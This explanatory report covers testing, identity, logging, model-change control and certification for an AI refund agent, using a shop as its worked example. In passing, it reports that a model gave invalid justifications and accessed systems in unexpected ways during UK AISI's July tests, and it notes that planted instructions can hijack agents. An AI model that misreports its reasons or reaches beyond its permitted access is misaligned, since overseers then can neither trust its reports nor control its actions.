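An agent that passes 80 of 100 tasks scores 80%, plus or minus 8 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. The refund agent completed 174 of 200 requests, or 87%, plus or minus 5 points, so its true rate could be below the shop's minimum of 85%.

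The formula is unreliable when there are few failures, and other methods, such as the Wilson interval, work better. The agent wrongly paid 5 of 50 invalid claims, which gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 21% for its true rate of wrong payments, so it clearly misses the shop's 2% limit. Even no wrong payments on those 50 claims would not have shown that it met the limit. Showing that would take about 150 invalid claims with no wrong payments.

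Testing two agents on the same requests can make it easier to tell which is better. Suppose the vendor's current version passes 80 of 100 requests and a new version passes 87 of a different 100. The margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 10 points, so the new version may be no better. If both versions face the same 100 requests, the shop can compare them request by request. Their results might differ on only nine, with the new version passing eight of those and the current version passing one. The margin of error then falls to about 6 points, so the new version is probably better.

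Rerunning the same scripts is no substitute for writing new ones. Twenty scripts run five times each give 100 results, but if the agent handles each script the same way every time, the shop has learned about only 20 requests. At a score of 80%, the margin is then 18 points instead of 8. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, the score on these exact questions, from generalised accuracy, the score on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The shop needs generalised accuracy because its customers' requests will differ from the 200 scripts.

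These margins account only for chance. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that agents' rankings also vary with the mix of easy and hard tasks, the runtime and the judge. Errors in the answer key also bias the score, and making the test larger doesn't reduce that bias.

### Whether the test measures the job

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. NIST lists it among the open questions in measuring AI because claims about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, often don't match what the benchmark measures.

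Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when people graded the models' work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met the standard on any task.

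*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an article about an earlier round, gives three reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match human performance. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch's own tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

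The 17-point gap is good evidence that two agents can tie on an index without doing a job equally well. Its exact size is less certain because there may have been few tasks. The earlier round had 11, and if November's had about as many, one task on which Fable got full marks and Astra got nothing would account for about 9 of the 17 points. Hand grading also depends on the graders' judgement, and one research group's work is a narrow sample of jobs.

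The shop can check the construct validity of its own test during the gradual rollout, when staff approve every refund. If the agent makes the right decision on 89% of the scripts but staff have to correct a quarter of its live proposals, the scripts are missing something that real customers do. Until then, the test report should make a narrow claim, such as "completed 87% of 200 scripted refund requests in English", rather than "handles customer service", which the test can't support.

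### What evaluators should document

In January 2026, NIST announced draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance covers language models and agents and still appears to be a draft. NIST divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the individual practices. Evaluators should state what they want to measure, justify the benchmark, record the settings, look for bugs, quantify uncertainty, and qualify their claims. They should also consider publishing results for each item. Releasing transcripts is an emerging practice. Princeton mainly criticizes NIST for treating the number of trials mostly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. It wants repeated runs to be a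 basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent is consistent. Princeton's argument is stronger than NIST's for an agent that moves money without a person checking each payment.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft lists the scaffold, the agent's budget and its stopping conditions among the settings to record, but does not specify what should trigger a new evaluation.

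The network's guidance of July 2026 builds on NIST's draft and has a more detailed list of records:

- the versions of the model and of the evaluation code, and the company that runs the model
- the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rules
- full logs of the agent's work and of any AI grader's decisions
- every setting tried during tuning, including those the evaluator discarded
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

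Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. NIST's broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations that need to design a custom test, and it covers agents.

ISO/IEC 42119 is SC 42's series on testing AI. Its overview, published in 2025, applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. Those standards describe documents such as test plans, test cases, incident reports and completion reports. They predate agents built on language models, so a team that uses their templates should add fields for the scaffold, the number of trials and the grader. The 42119 series also includes unfinished projects on red teaming and generative AI.

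ITU-T's texts seem to address few of these problems. To make results comparable, the editors of F.ACAIA-B should require the same scaffold and number of trials for every agent tested. The robustness indicators planned for Y.EI-AIS could reveal when an agent succeeds only on familiar wording. ITU's public summaries of these drafts and of F.748.46 do not mention faulty success checks, leaked test material, shortcuts or checks on AI graders. The full texts may cover these points, but a contract that cites F.748.46 should address them separately.

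### A minimum test report for the refund agent

The shop should ask the vendor or laboratory for a report with at least the entries below. The results are invented for an example in which the evaluator ran each of the 200 scripts five times.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Decides typed refund requests in English; not tested on photos or other languages |
| System tested | Exact versions of the model, scaffold, instructions and tools; the model's supplier and settings; dates of the runs |
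| Tasks | 120 claims to pay, 30 to send to staff, 50 to refuse; written by the shop and not shown to the vendor |
| Success check | Final records, handover to staff and sequence of calls; a program that takes the correct steps passes all 200 |
| Trivial agents | Doing nothing passes 50 scripts (25%); paying everything passes 120 (60%) |
| Average completion | 870 of 1,000 runs (87%), plus or minus 4 points |
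| Completed in all five runs | 152 of 200 scripts (76%) |
| Wrong payments | 25 of 250 runs on invalid claims (10%), plus or minus 7 points; at least one on 9 of the 50 claims |
| AI grader | Used only for replies; compared with staff on 100 replies, and passed 8 of the 20 bad ones |
| Log review | All 130 failed runs and 50 successful ones; number of shortcuts and broken scripts found, and what the evaluator did about them |
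| Cost | Tokens and pence per completed request, including failed attempts |
| Attacks | Separate results for each goal, with the number of attempts and the testers' hours |
| Exclusions | Every run left out of the scores, with the reason |

The margins in the table are based on the number of scripts rather than the number of runs, because five runs of one script do not represent five different customers. The evaluator should also give the shop the full logs so that someone else can recalculate the scores. If the vendor will not identify the scaffold or release the logs, the shop should treat the 87% as an advertising claim and run the 200 scripts itself.

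## Controlling the agent in service: identity, records and changes of model

A test report describes one version of the refund agent at the time of the test. After launch, the shop has to know which software is moving its money, on whose authority, and whether it is still the version the evaluator tested.

### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to a shop's systems is to give it the login of someone who already has access. Suppose the refund agent uses the account of Priya, a customer-service supervisor. The payment records will then attribute the agent's refunds to Priya, including those she never saw. The agent can also do everything else her account allows, such as approving refunds of up to £250. And the shop can't lock the agent out without locking Priya out too.

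NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes this kind of credential sharing as already common. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

Whenever the agent tries to do something, three questions arise, namely which agent this is (identification), whether it can prove it (authentication), and what it may do (authorization). An agent has no authority of its own, so someone has to grant it some, which is called delegation. The refund agent needs two delegations, one from the shop, which lets it pay refunds, and one from the customer, whose login limits those refunds to her own orders.

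Systems usually delegate authority to an agent by giving it a token, a short digital message that states what its holder may do. Many issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so someone who copies a long-lived token from a configuration file can use it until it expires. NIST recommends tokens that cover a narrow task and expire soon. An OAuth extension called DPoP makes the sender prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

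### One refund, from customer to payment system

With separate identities and tokens, the kettle refund could work like this:

1. The customer logs in to the shop's website, which confirms that she is customer 5521.
2. The scaffold proves its own identity to the shop's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It could use SPIFFE, a framework that gives software cryptographic identities.
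3. The server issues a token that lets the refund agent read customer 5521's orders for five minutes.
4. The model outputs a call to look up order 1182. The scaffold attaches the token, and the database checks that the order belongs to customer 5521.
5. The model outputs a call to refund £40. The scaffold asks the server for a second token, and the server checks the £100 limit, earlier refunds on the order and the daily ceiling before issuing it.
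6. The payment system checks the second token, pays the £40 and records the token's number.

The second token covers this payment and nothing else.

| Entry in the payment token | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | refund-agent-01 | Confusion with a member of staff |
| Acting for | The shop, at the request of customer 5521 | Refunds on other customers' orders |
| Action | One refund of up to £40 on order 1182, to the original card | A larger, second or redirected payment |
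| Recipient | The payment system | Use of the token on another system |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | Use of an old copy |

For a £140 refund, the token would also identify the member of staff who approved it. The scaffold attaches tokens after the model produces its call, so they never appear in the model's context.

If the vendor adds a second agent to arrange returns with the courier, that agent should have less authority than the refund agent. The refund agent could pass on permission to book a collection for order 1182, but not permission to pay. NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to carry such limits along a chain of agents.

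Waiting for a token to expire is too slow in an emergency. The shop's stop switch passes its test only if no refund goes out more than 10 seconds after someone uses it, but a payment token issued just before the stop would stay valid for up to a minute. The payment system therefore also has to check a list of suspended agents before each payment. Cancelling authority early in this way is called revocation.

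Giving an agent an identity does little to prevent hijacking, because a hijacked refund agent still has a genuine identity and a valid token. But the token caps the loss, and the records show which agent made the payment.

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorizing them, delegating access to them, logging their actions, and tracking the data and prompts that influence them. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools.

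The paper mostly raises questions, such as how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. This is fairly easy to answer for the refund agent, which has two tools and a fixed procedure, but much harder for a coding agent that may need any file on a machine.

The project will begin with agents that an organisation runs on its own systems. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, but a shop will meet those too, such as when a customer sends her own agent to claim a refund. If she has given the agent her password, the shop may be unable to tell it from her. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that bind agents to their users. In the meantime, the shop should count claims per customer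 account, however they arrive, because an agent can file them much faster than a person.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they recommend how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. A shop could use the guidelines to question its vendor. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series in October.

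NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The page has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE accepts feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes a working example built from commercial products. The Coalition for Secure AI has already published industry guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

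### ITU's focus group on trust and identity

On 9 July 2026, ITU launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but cannot approve Recommendations. This one reports to Study Group 17, where its ideas must still go through drafting and approval.

The ITU group starts from the problem that hijacking exposes, that identity alone is not enough to justify trust. For ITU, the core question is "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". Under the group's terms of reference, trust is time-bound. It is established, continually evaluated, and withdrawn when the evidence gets worse. That evidence could include "behavioural trust signals", such as a departure from the agent's normal pattern of actions. The group may also study what should trigger human intervention.

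One suggested deliverable would cover payments, including schemes from Mastercard and Visa. It would be the most relevant one for a refund agent, but it appears in an annex of examples, so the group may never write it. Agent protocols and AI governance are out of scope.

The Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026) scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December at UNESCO in Paris, hosted by the French interior ministry. No account of the outcome seems to have appeared by 5 December. The alliance, which supports the group, says it has 42 Member States and 400 participants. Those figures show wide interest but not agreement on any text. The second meeting is planned for 19 January 2027.

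### What the records must contain

Suppose a customer receives two £40 refunds for the same kettle. To find out why, the shop needs a record of everything that passed between the model, the scaffold and the tools.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model, including the order record | What did the agent know, and had anyone planted instructions in it? |
| Model's exact output | Which actions did it request? |
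| Versions of the model, scaffold and instructions | Was this the agent that the shop approved? |
| Token number and result of each permission check | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Each tool's response, including any failure to respond | What did the agent learn after it acted? |
| Approver's name, decision and the facts on the screen | What did the person agree to? |
| Payment system's own entry | Did the money move? |

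The log shows a refund call at 10:02:11, no response for 30 seconds, and a second call at 10:02:41. The payment system's entries show that both payments went through. The fault is therefore in the retry, and the shop can fix it by giving each refund a unique reference so that the payment system rejects duplicates. Without the record of the missing response, staff might have spent days rewriting the refund policy.

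ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for this kind of record, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* pairs it with a risk management system. An organisation needs to know its risks to decide which events to log. Because the standard is for AI systems in general, a shop should check that it covers tool calls, tokens and approvals, and write any missing ones into the contract.

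ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, is finished or nearly so. The ballot on the draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2026) closed on 10 February 2026, and the text had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The project page of DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*), dates the international text to 2026 and describes the European version as a final draft. A buyer should check the standard's status in ISO's catalogue before citing it. Smith links the standard to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so most shops would adopt the standard by choice.

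The shop must also be able to trust the log. If each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the shop should compare the log with the payment system every day. If the payment system made 60 refunds and the log contains 59, the shop should find out why one is missing.

### Privacy and the model's own explanations

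The most useful record, the exact input sent to the model, is also the most intrusive. It may contain a customer's address, a photo of her kitchen, or an illness she mentioned as the reason for a return. EU data protection law favours keeping less of this data. Investigators will want more of it, and NIST's interest in tracking the source of every prompt and data input also favours keeping more.

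As a compromise, the shop could split the log. It could keep times, amounts, versions and token numbers for as long as it keeps its accounts, and hold the full text for 90 days in a separate store that two named people can open. If someone discovers a fraud in the fourth month, the shop will no longer have the text that would explain it. It can reduce that risk by keeping the text of disputed refunds for longer. It should strip live tokens and keys from both parts of the log, since NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in log files.

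An agent's record of its reasons cannot replace the full text, because an explanation is also model output and can be plausible without describing what produced the decision. Claude Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications in the replay of UK AISI's July incident, which is a reason for caution.

An explanation is still useful as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the agent records that it paid a claim because the photo showed a crack. The evaluator can run the logged case 20 times with the photo and 20 times without it. If the agent pays 19 times in each set, the photo made little difference. The shop needs the full text to run this test, so it has to do so within the 90 days.

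ITU's Study Group 17 plans to describe a manifest in XSTR.aam, a verifiable statement that ties an agent's identity to the purpose and scope its operator has declared. With a manifest, the shop could prove that it had declared "refunds of up to £100". The payment records would show whether the agent kept to that limit.

### Changing the model

Model governance is control over which model an agent uses, who approves it, and what must be retested when it changes. For the refund agent, it could be a procedure of five steps:

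1. Approve the model. The head of customer service, who owns the agent, signs for one exact version on the strength of its test report.
2. Fix the version. The vendor requests that version from the supplier, rather than a general name that always leads to the latest one. The scaffold logs the version it receives and stops if it is wrong.
3. List what depends on the model. The list includes the agent's instructions, which someone wrote and adjusted for this model, and every test result.
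4. Retest after a change, before the new version handles real money.
5. Keep a way back. The vendor stores the old instructions and scaffold settings along with the old version, because instructions that suit the new model may not suit the old one. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the way back is for staff to handle refunds.

How much to retest depends on the change.

| Change | Minimum retest |
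|---|---|
| New model version | All 200 scripts five times, newly developed attacks, and the planted requests for approvers |
| New instructions or refund policy | All 200 scripts and the attack tests |
| New tool or wider permission | A new risk rating, every limit and the attack tests |
| Urgent security fix | The 50 most important scripts the same day and the rest within a week, with a £25 limit until then |

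A change of model is a reason to retest the staff who approve the agent's actions, because the new model may write more convincing summaries and they may then miss more of its mistakes.

To catch an unannounced change of model, the shop can send the agent the same 50 requests in the sandbox every day and count the decisions that differ from an agreed baseline. If each decision has a 4% chance of differing on an ordinary day, two differences are typical. If the requests are also independent, eight or more differences would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand, so a day with eight is strong evidence that something in the agent has changed.

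Existing texts give little guidance on what to do when a supplier updates its model, and there seems to be no standard on model governance for agents. None of the 25 agent items in the programme of ITU's Study Group 17 is devoted to that subject. The closest is X.aiidm, a planned text which would set a common format for describing an agent's identity, including a way to bind that identity to the agent's model. If a vendor swapped the model, the agent's description would have to change and other companies could ask for new tests, but ITU's summary does not mention any duty to carry them out. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks does not specify what should trigger a new evaluation, and ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for managing AI in an organisation, is not specific to agents.

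The shop therefore has to rely on its contract. The contract should require, say, 90 days' notice of a new version and access to it for testing, and let the shop stay on the old version until the new one passes.

### Trust scores between agents

Retesting after each change still leaves long gaps between tests, so some standards writers want to assess agents continuously. The focus group's plans include continuous assessment, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). Study Group 17 has a more specific proposal in XSTR.atcp, a planned technical report. It would define how one agent sends another a trust score with a confidence interval, how to bind the score cryptographically to the agent's verified identity, and how to combine scores when several agents work together. The latest public sign of progress is *Proposed revised text for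 draft new Technical Report ITU-T XSTR.atcp* (2026), which the Ukrainian company Management Company Elixir submitted in August.

Suppose the courier's agent tells the refund agent that a kettle has come back, and attaches a trust score of 0.97 with an interval of 0.95 to 0.98. The cryptography can prove who issued the score and that nobody altered it, but not that 0.97 is correct or what it measures.

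A score needs to measure how often a definite event occurs. If warehouse staff checked 400 of the courier agent's reports in November and found 388 accurate, the score would be 97%, with the interval above, and the refund agent's owner would know what the number meant. The interval would not apply to December's reports if the courier changed its model on 1 December. It also depends on future reports resembling past ones, which they won't if a fraudster discovers how to trigger false reports and does so as often as possible.

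Combining scores is harder still. Suppose a second agent checks every refund, and each agent is wrong on 5% of claims. Both will be wrong on 0.25% of claims if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can be right in both. XSTR.atcp would need to include what the agents have in common, starting with the model.

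The evidence for a score should come from someone other than the agent's maker and cover recent outcomes on similar tasks with the same version of the agent. Attack results belong in a separate score, along with a statement of how hard the testers tried. The shop should use even a well-supported score only to be stricter. It could send a claim to staff if the courier's agent has a low score, but it should never raise the £100 limit because of a high one, since a fraudster would try to obtain a high score.

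### When to suspend the refund agent

The shop has the logs and the payment records, so it can assess its own agent with better evidence than an outside score. The levels below are invented for a shop that pays 60 refunds a day.

| Indicator | Usual level | Investigate at | Suspend at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds with no matching log entry | 0 | – | 1 |
| Conversations handled by an unapproved model version | 0 | – | 1 |
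| Replies that reveal another customer's data | 0 | – | 1 |
| Forbidden calls that the payment system blocks, per day | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Changed decisions on the 50 daily requests | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong refunds in a weekly sample of 140 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong refusals in a weekly sample of 50 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total refunds in a day | £2,100 | £3,000 | £4,000 |

For the weekly sample, staff check 20 randomly chosen refunds a day. If 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, staff will find seven or more wrong ones in only about one week in 43, so false alarms will be rare. If 10% are wrong, they will find at least seven in 99% of weeks. Waiting a week for that result would cost the shop about £1,470 (420 refunds × 10% × £35), which it may accept because the daily ceiling rules out a much larger loss. Checks on the first three indicators can't be left for a week, so software should run them continuously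 and suspend the agent without asking anyone.

Comparing the live samples with the 50 daily requests helps locate a fault. If wrong refunds increase but the agent handles the 50 requests as before, its customers have probably changed, as they might after Christmas or when a new fraud spreads. If the agent also gets worse at the 50 requests, the shop should suspect the model or the scaffold.

The owner should restart a suspended agent only after someone has found and fixed the cause and rerun the relevant tests. The agent should then start again with the £25 limit. If nobody can find the cause, the vendor should restore the last approved version and test it before it makes any payments.

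## Having the results reviewed, audited or certified

Nearly all the evidence about the refund agent comes from the vendor and the shop's head of customer service, who both want to keep it in service, so the shop may want someone else to check. Conformity assessment can mean anything from the vendor's own signed statement to a certificate from an outside body, and a buyer needs to know which kind they are getting.

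### Four kinds of check

| Check | Who does it | What it would establish about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vendor | The vendor takes responsibility for a stated claim, such as conformity to F.748.46 |
| Outside review | Experts with no stake in the sale | The evidence supports the 87% completion score for the version tested |
| Audit of the organisation | A certification body | The vendor follows set procedures for risk, testing and changes |
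| Certification of the product | A certification body, usually with a laboratory | The agent met fixed requirements, and the body keeps checking that it still does |

A declaration adds no evidence, but if the vendor makes it in the contract, the shop has a remedy should it prove false.

An outside reviewer can check the vendor's evidence by sampling it. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 of the 1,000 logged runs at random, rescores them by hand and finds no mistakes. If 5% of all the runs were scored wrongly, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the true error rate is probably below 5%. Reviewers can also accept a conclusion while doubting the case for it, as METR did in October with Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk.

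The shop would learn the most from product certification, but there seems to be no international standard for certifying agents. ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems, was still in development in July, according to the Luxembourg government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that SC 42 has a joint working group on such schemes with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. For now, a vendor that advertises a "certified agent" is probably using a private scheme, and the buyer should ask for the scheme's requirements and pass marks.

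### Certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, check whether they work, and correct them when they don't. The standard covers organisations that develop AI, sell it or only use it, so both the vendor and the shop could seek a certificate.

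ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds rules on AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. IEC (2025) classes the certifiers' work as third-party conformity assessment, meaning the certifier must be independent of the organisation it certifies. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from Britain's national standards body, gives the newness of the market as the reason for specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff.

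ISO (2025) lists accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, among the intended users of ISO/IEC 42006. A buyer should check whether the certifier is accredited and whether the accreditation covers that standard. Certifiers that issued certificates before July 2025 had no final standard on auditing AI management to follow.

### Why a certified vendor can sell an unsafe agent

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the vendor's own tests show that the refund agent pays 10% of invalid claims. The product manager rates the risk as tolerable because few customers cheat, and a director signs the decision. The auditor can confirm that the assessment took place, that the right person signed it and that the vendor reviews it every six months. The vendor deserves its certificate, even though the shop that bought the agent has a limit of 2%.

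The auditor may also never look at the refund agent, because auditors work from samples. If the vendor sells 40 agents and the auditor opens the files of five at random, the refund agent has a one-in-eight chance of being among them. The certificate may cover only part of the company, and its scope statement should show this. Certificates normally last three years, with a visit each year, and the vendor may change the model several times between visits.

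Supporters of management standards can reply that a test misses more, because it covers only one version at one time. If the vendor commissions a test in January and the supplier then releases four new versions of the model in a year, the January report will still be accurate, but about a version that no longer handles refunds. A good change procedure would catch all four new versions, and a good complaints procedure would pick up a fraud that the test scripts had left out. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) similarly argues that a related European standard helps organisations to manage risk, ensure traceability and build in human oversight.

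The supporters are right about what tests miss, but a change procedure protects the shop only if it leads to a new test with a pass mark. An auditor can check whether it does. The shop should ask for records of the last few model changes that show whether the vendor retested the agent, what the result was, and whether the new version went live before or after the test. Those records would be better evidence than a certificate or a single test report.

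### What agent developers disclose

Buyers will find compliance documents much more easily than test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public sources and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

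| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented compliance standard | 5 |
| No documented safety framework | 10 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The three agents with documented third-party testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found nothing for 135 of 240 safety entries (56%). This share was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The vendor of a refund agent could well build its agent on one of these business platforms.

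For example, HubSpot, which makes the Breeze platform for building business agents, documents compliance with several standards and laws, including SOC 2, a common audit of how a service company protects data. It also had an outside firm try to break into the system, but it didn't publish the method or the results. Breeze was one of four agents that could act autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. A buyer can't tell from the compliance documents whether Breeze is safe, though none of this shows that it is unsafe.

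The index measures only what developers publish, and some may test more than they disclose or share results privately with customers. It also leaves out agents built for a single job, such as the refund agent. Most of the companies it covers are large and closely watched, so smaller vendors probably publish no more than these do.

### How the EU AI Act uses standards

In the EU, a voluntary standard can have legal effect. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve results such as suitable accuracy and effective human oversight, but it leaves the method largely open. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write harmonised standards that set out a method. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal.

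Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that a provider who follows the cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. A provider may use another method but must show that it is adequate.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of these standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation, so a provider could follow it and still supply a bad agent. A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity, because only standards cited in the Official Journal do.

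Standards on how the AI system itself behaves will come later. In July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, none with "agent" in its title. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for an enquiry ballot in May.

To speed up this work, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry has a positive result. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so a valid objection may not change the first edition. Providers will probably be using that first edition when the high-risk duties begin.

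Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and unprepared national authorities.

### How the Act applies to agents

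The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is an AI system, and its provider's duties depend mostly on what the agent is for. Deciding refunds is not on the high-risk list. If the vendor extended the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would fall under the list's entry for judging creditworthiness. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also cover complex and interconnected systems, which is relevant to agents that work with other software, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

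Even a high-risk agent may not need an outside assessor. Among the listed uses, an outside assessor can currently be involved only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The vendor of the instalment agent would assess its own conformity and sign a declaration, subject to legal penalties if the declaration was wrong.

High-risk systems on sale before the new dates may stay on sale without new certification as long as their design does not change. If it changes significantly, all the duties apply. The recital explaining this rule does not settle whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change. It arguably should, since a new model can change every decision the agent makes, but vendors have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

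Which authority supervises an agent depends partly on who developed its model. The Commission's AI Office supervises most agents whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The refund agent's vendor buys its model from a supplier, so a national authority would supervise that agent.

The refund agent does fall under a lighter duty: since August 2026, its provider has had to design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. In the AI Agent Index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling people this, and business platforms generally left it to the businesses using them. The Index predates this duty, so a shop should check what its vendor does now.

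### The US commitments and the dispute over licensing

The main US arrangements cover companies that develop advanced models or supply their chips, rather than vendors that build agents on those models. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Such access is close to what went wrong in UK AISI's July tests.

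Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so they may start without agreed standards to audit against. None of the published commitments requires anyone to release the auditors' findings, so a buyer may learn only that a model's developer has an auditor.

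Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June lets the government spend up to a month checking the most powerful models for threats to national security before developers release them. Developers take part in this testing framework voluntarily.

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is licensing in practice, meaning that a company needs permission before it can sell. The order does not require a licence. But ten days after it was issued, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's products off the market may not feel free to refuse a test.

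The government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers and can't settle the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. The group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it, as Allen describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

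Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides a workable structure but should have made participation mandatory. A public law with binding tests and a right of appeal could satisfy both. With or without such a law, a test of a model's national security risks would not show whether the refund agent pays the wrong customers.

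### What an auditor can check today

Few agent standards are in force, so an auditor who examines the refund agent will mostly have to compare it with the shop's contract.

| Claim | What the auditor can check it against | Possible conclusion today |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes 87% of requests | The scripts, the logs, and F.748.46 with the formulas named in the contract | The score is right or wrong for those scripts |
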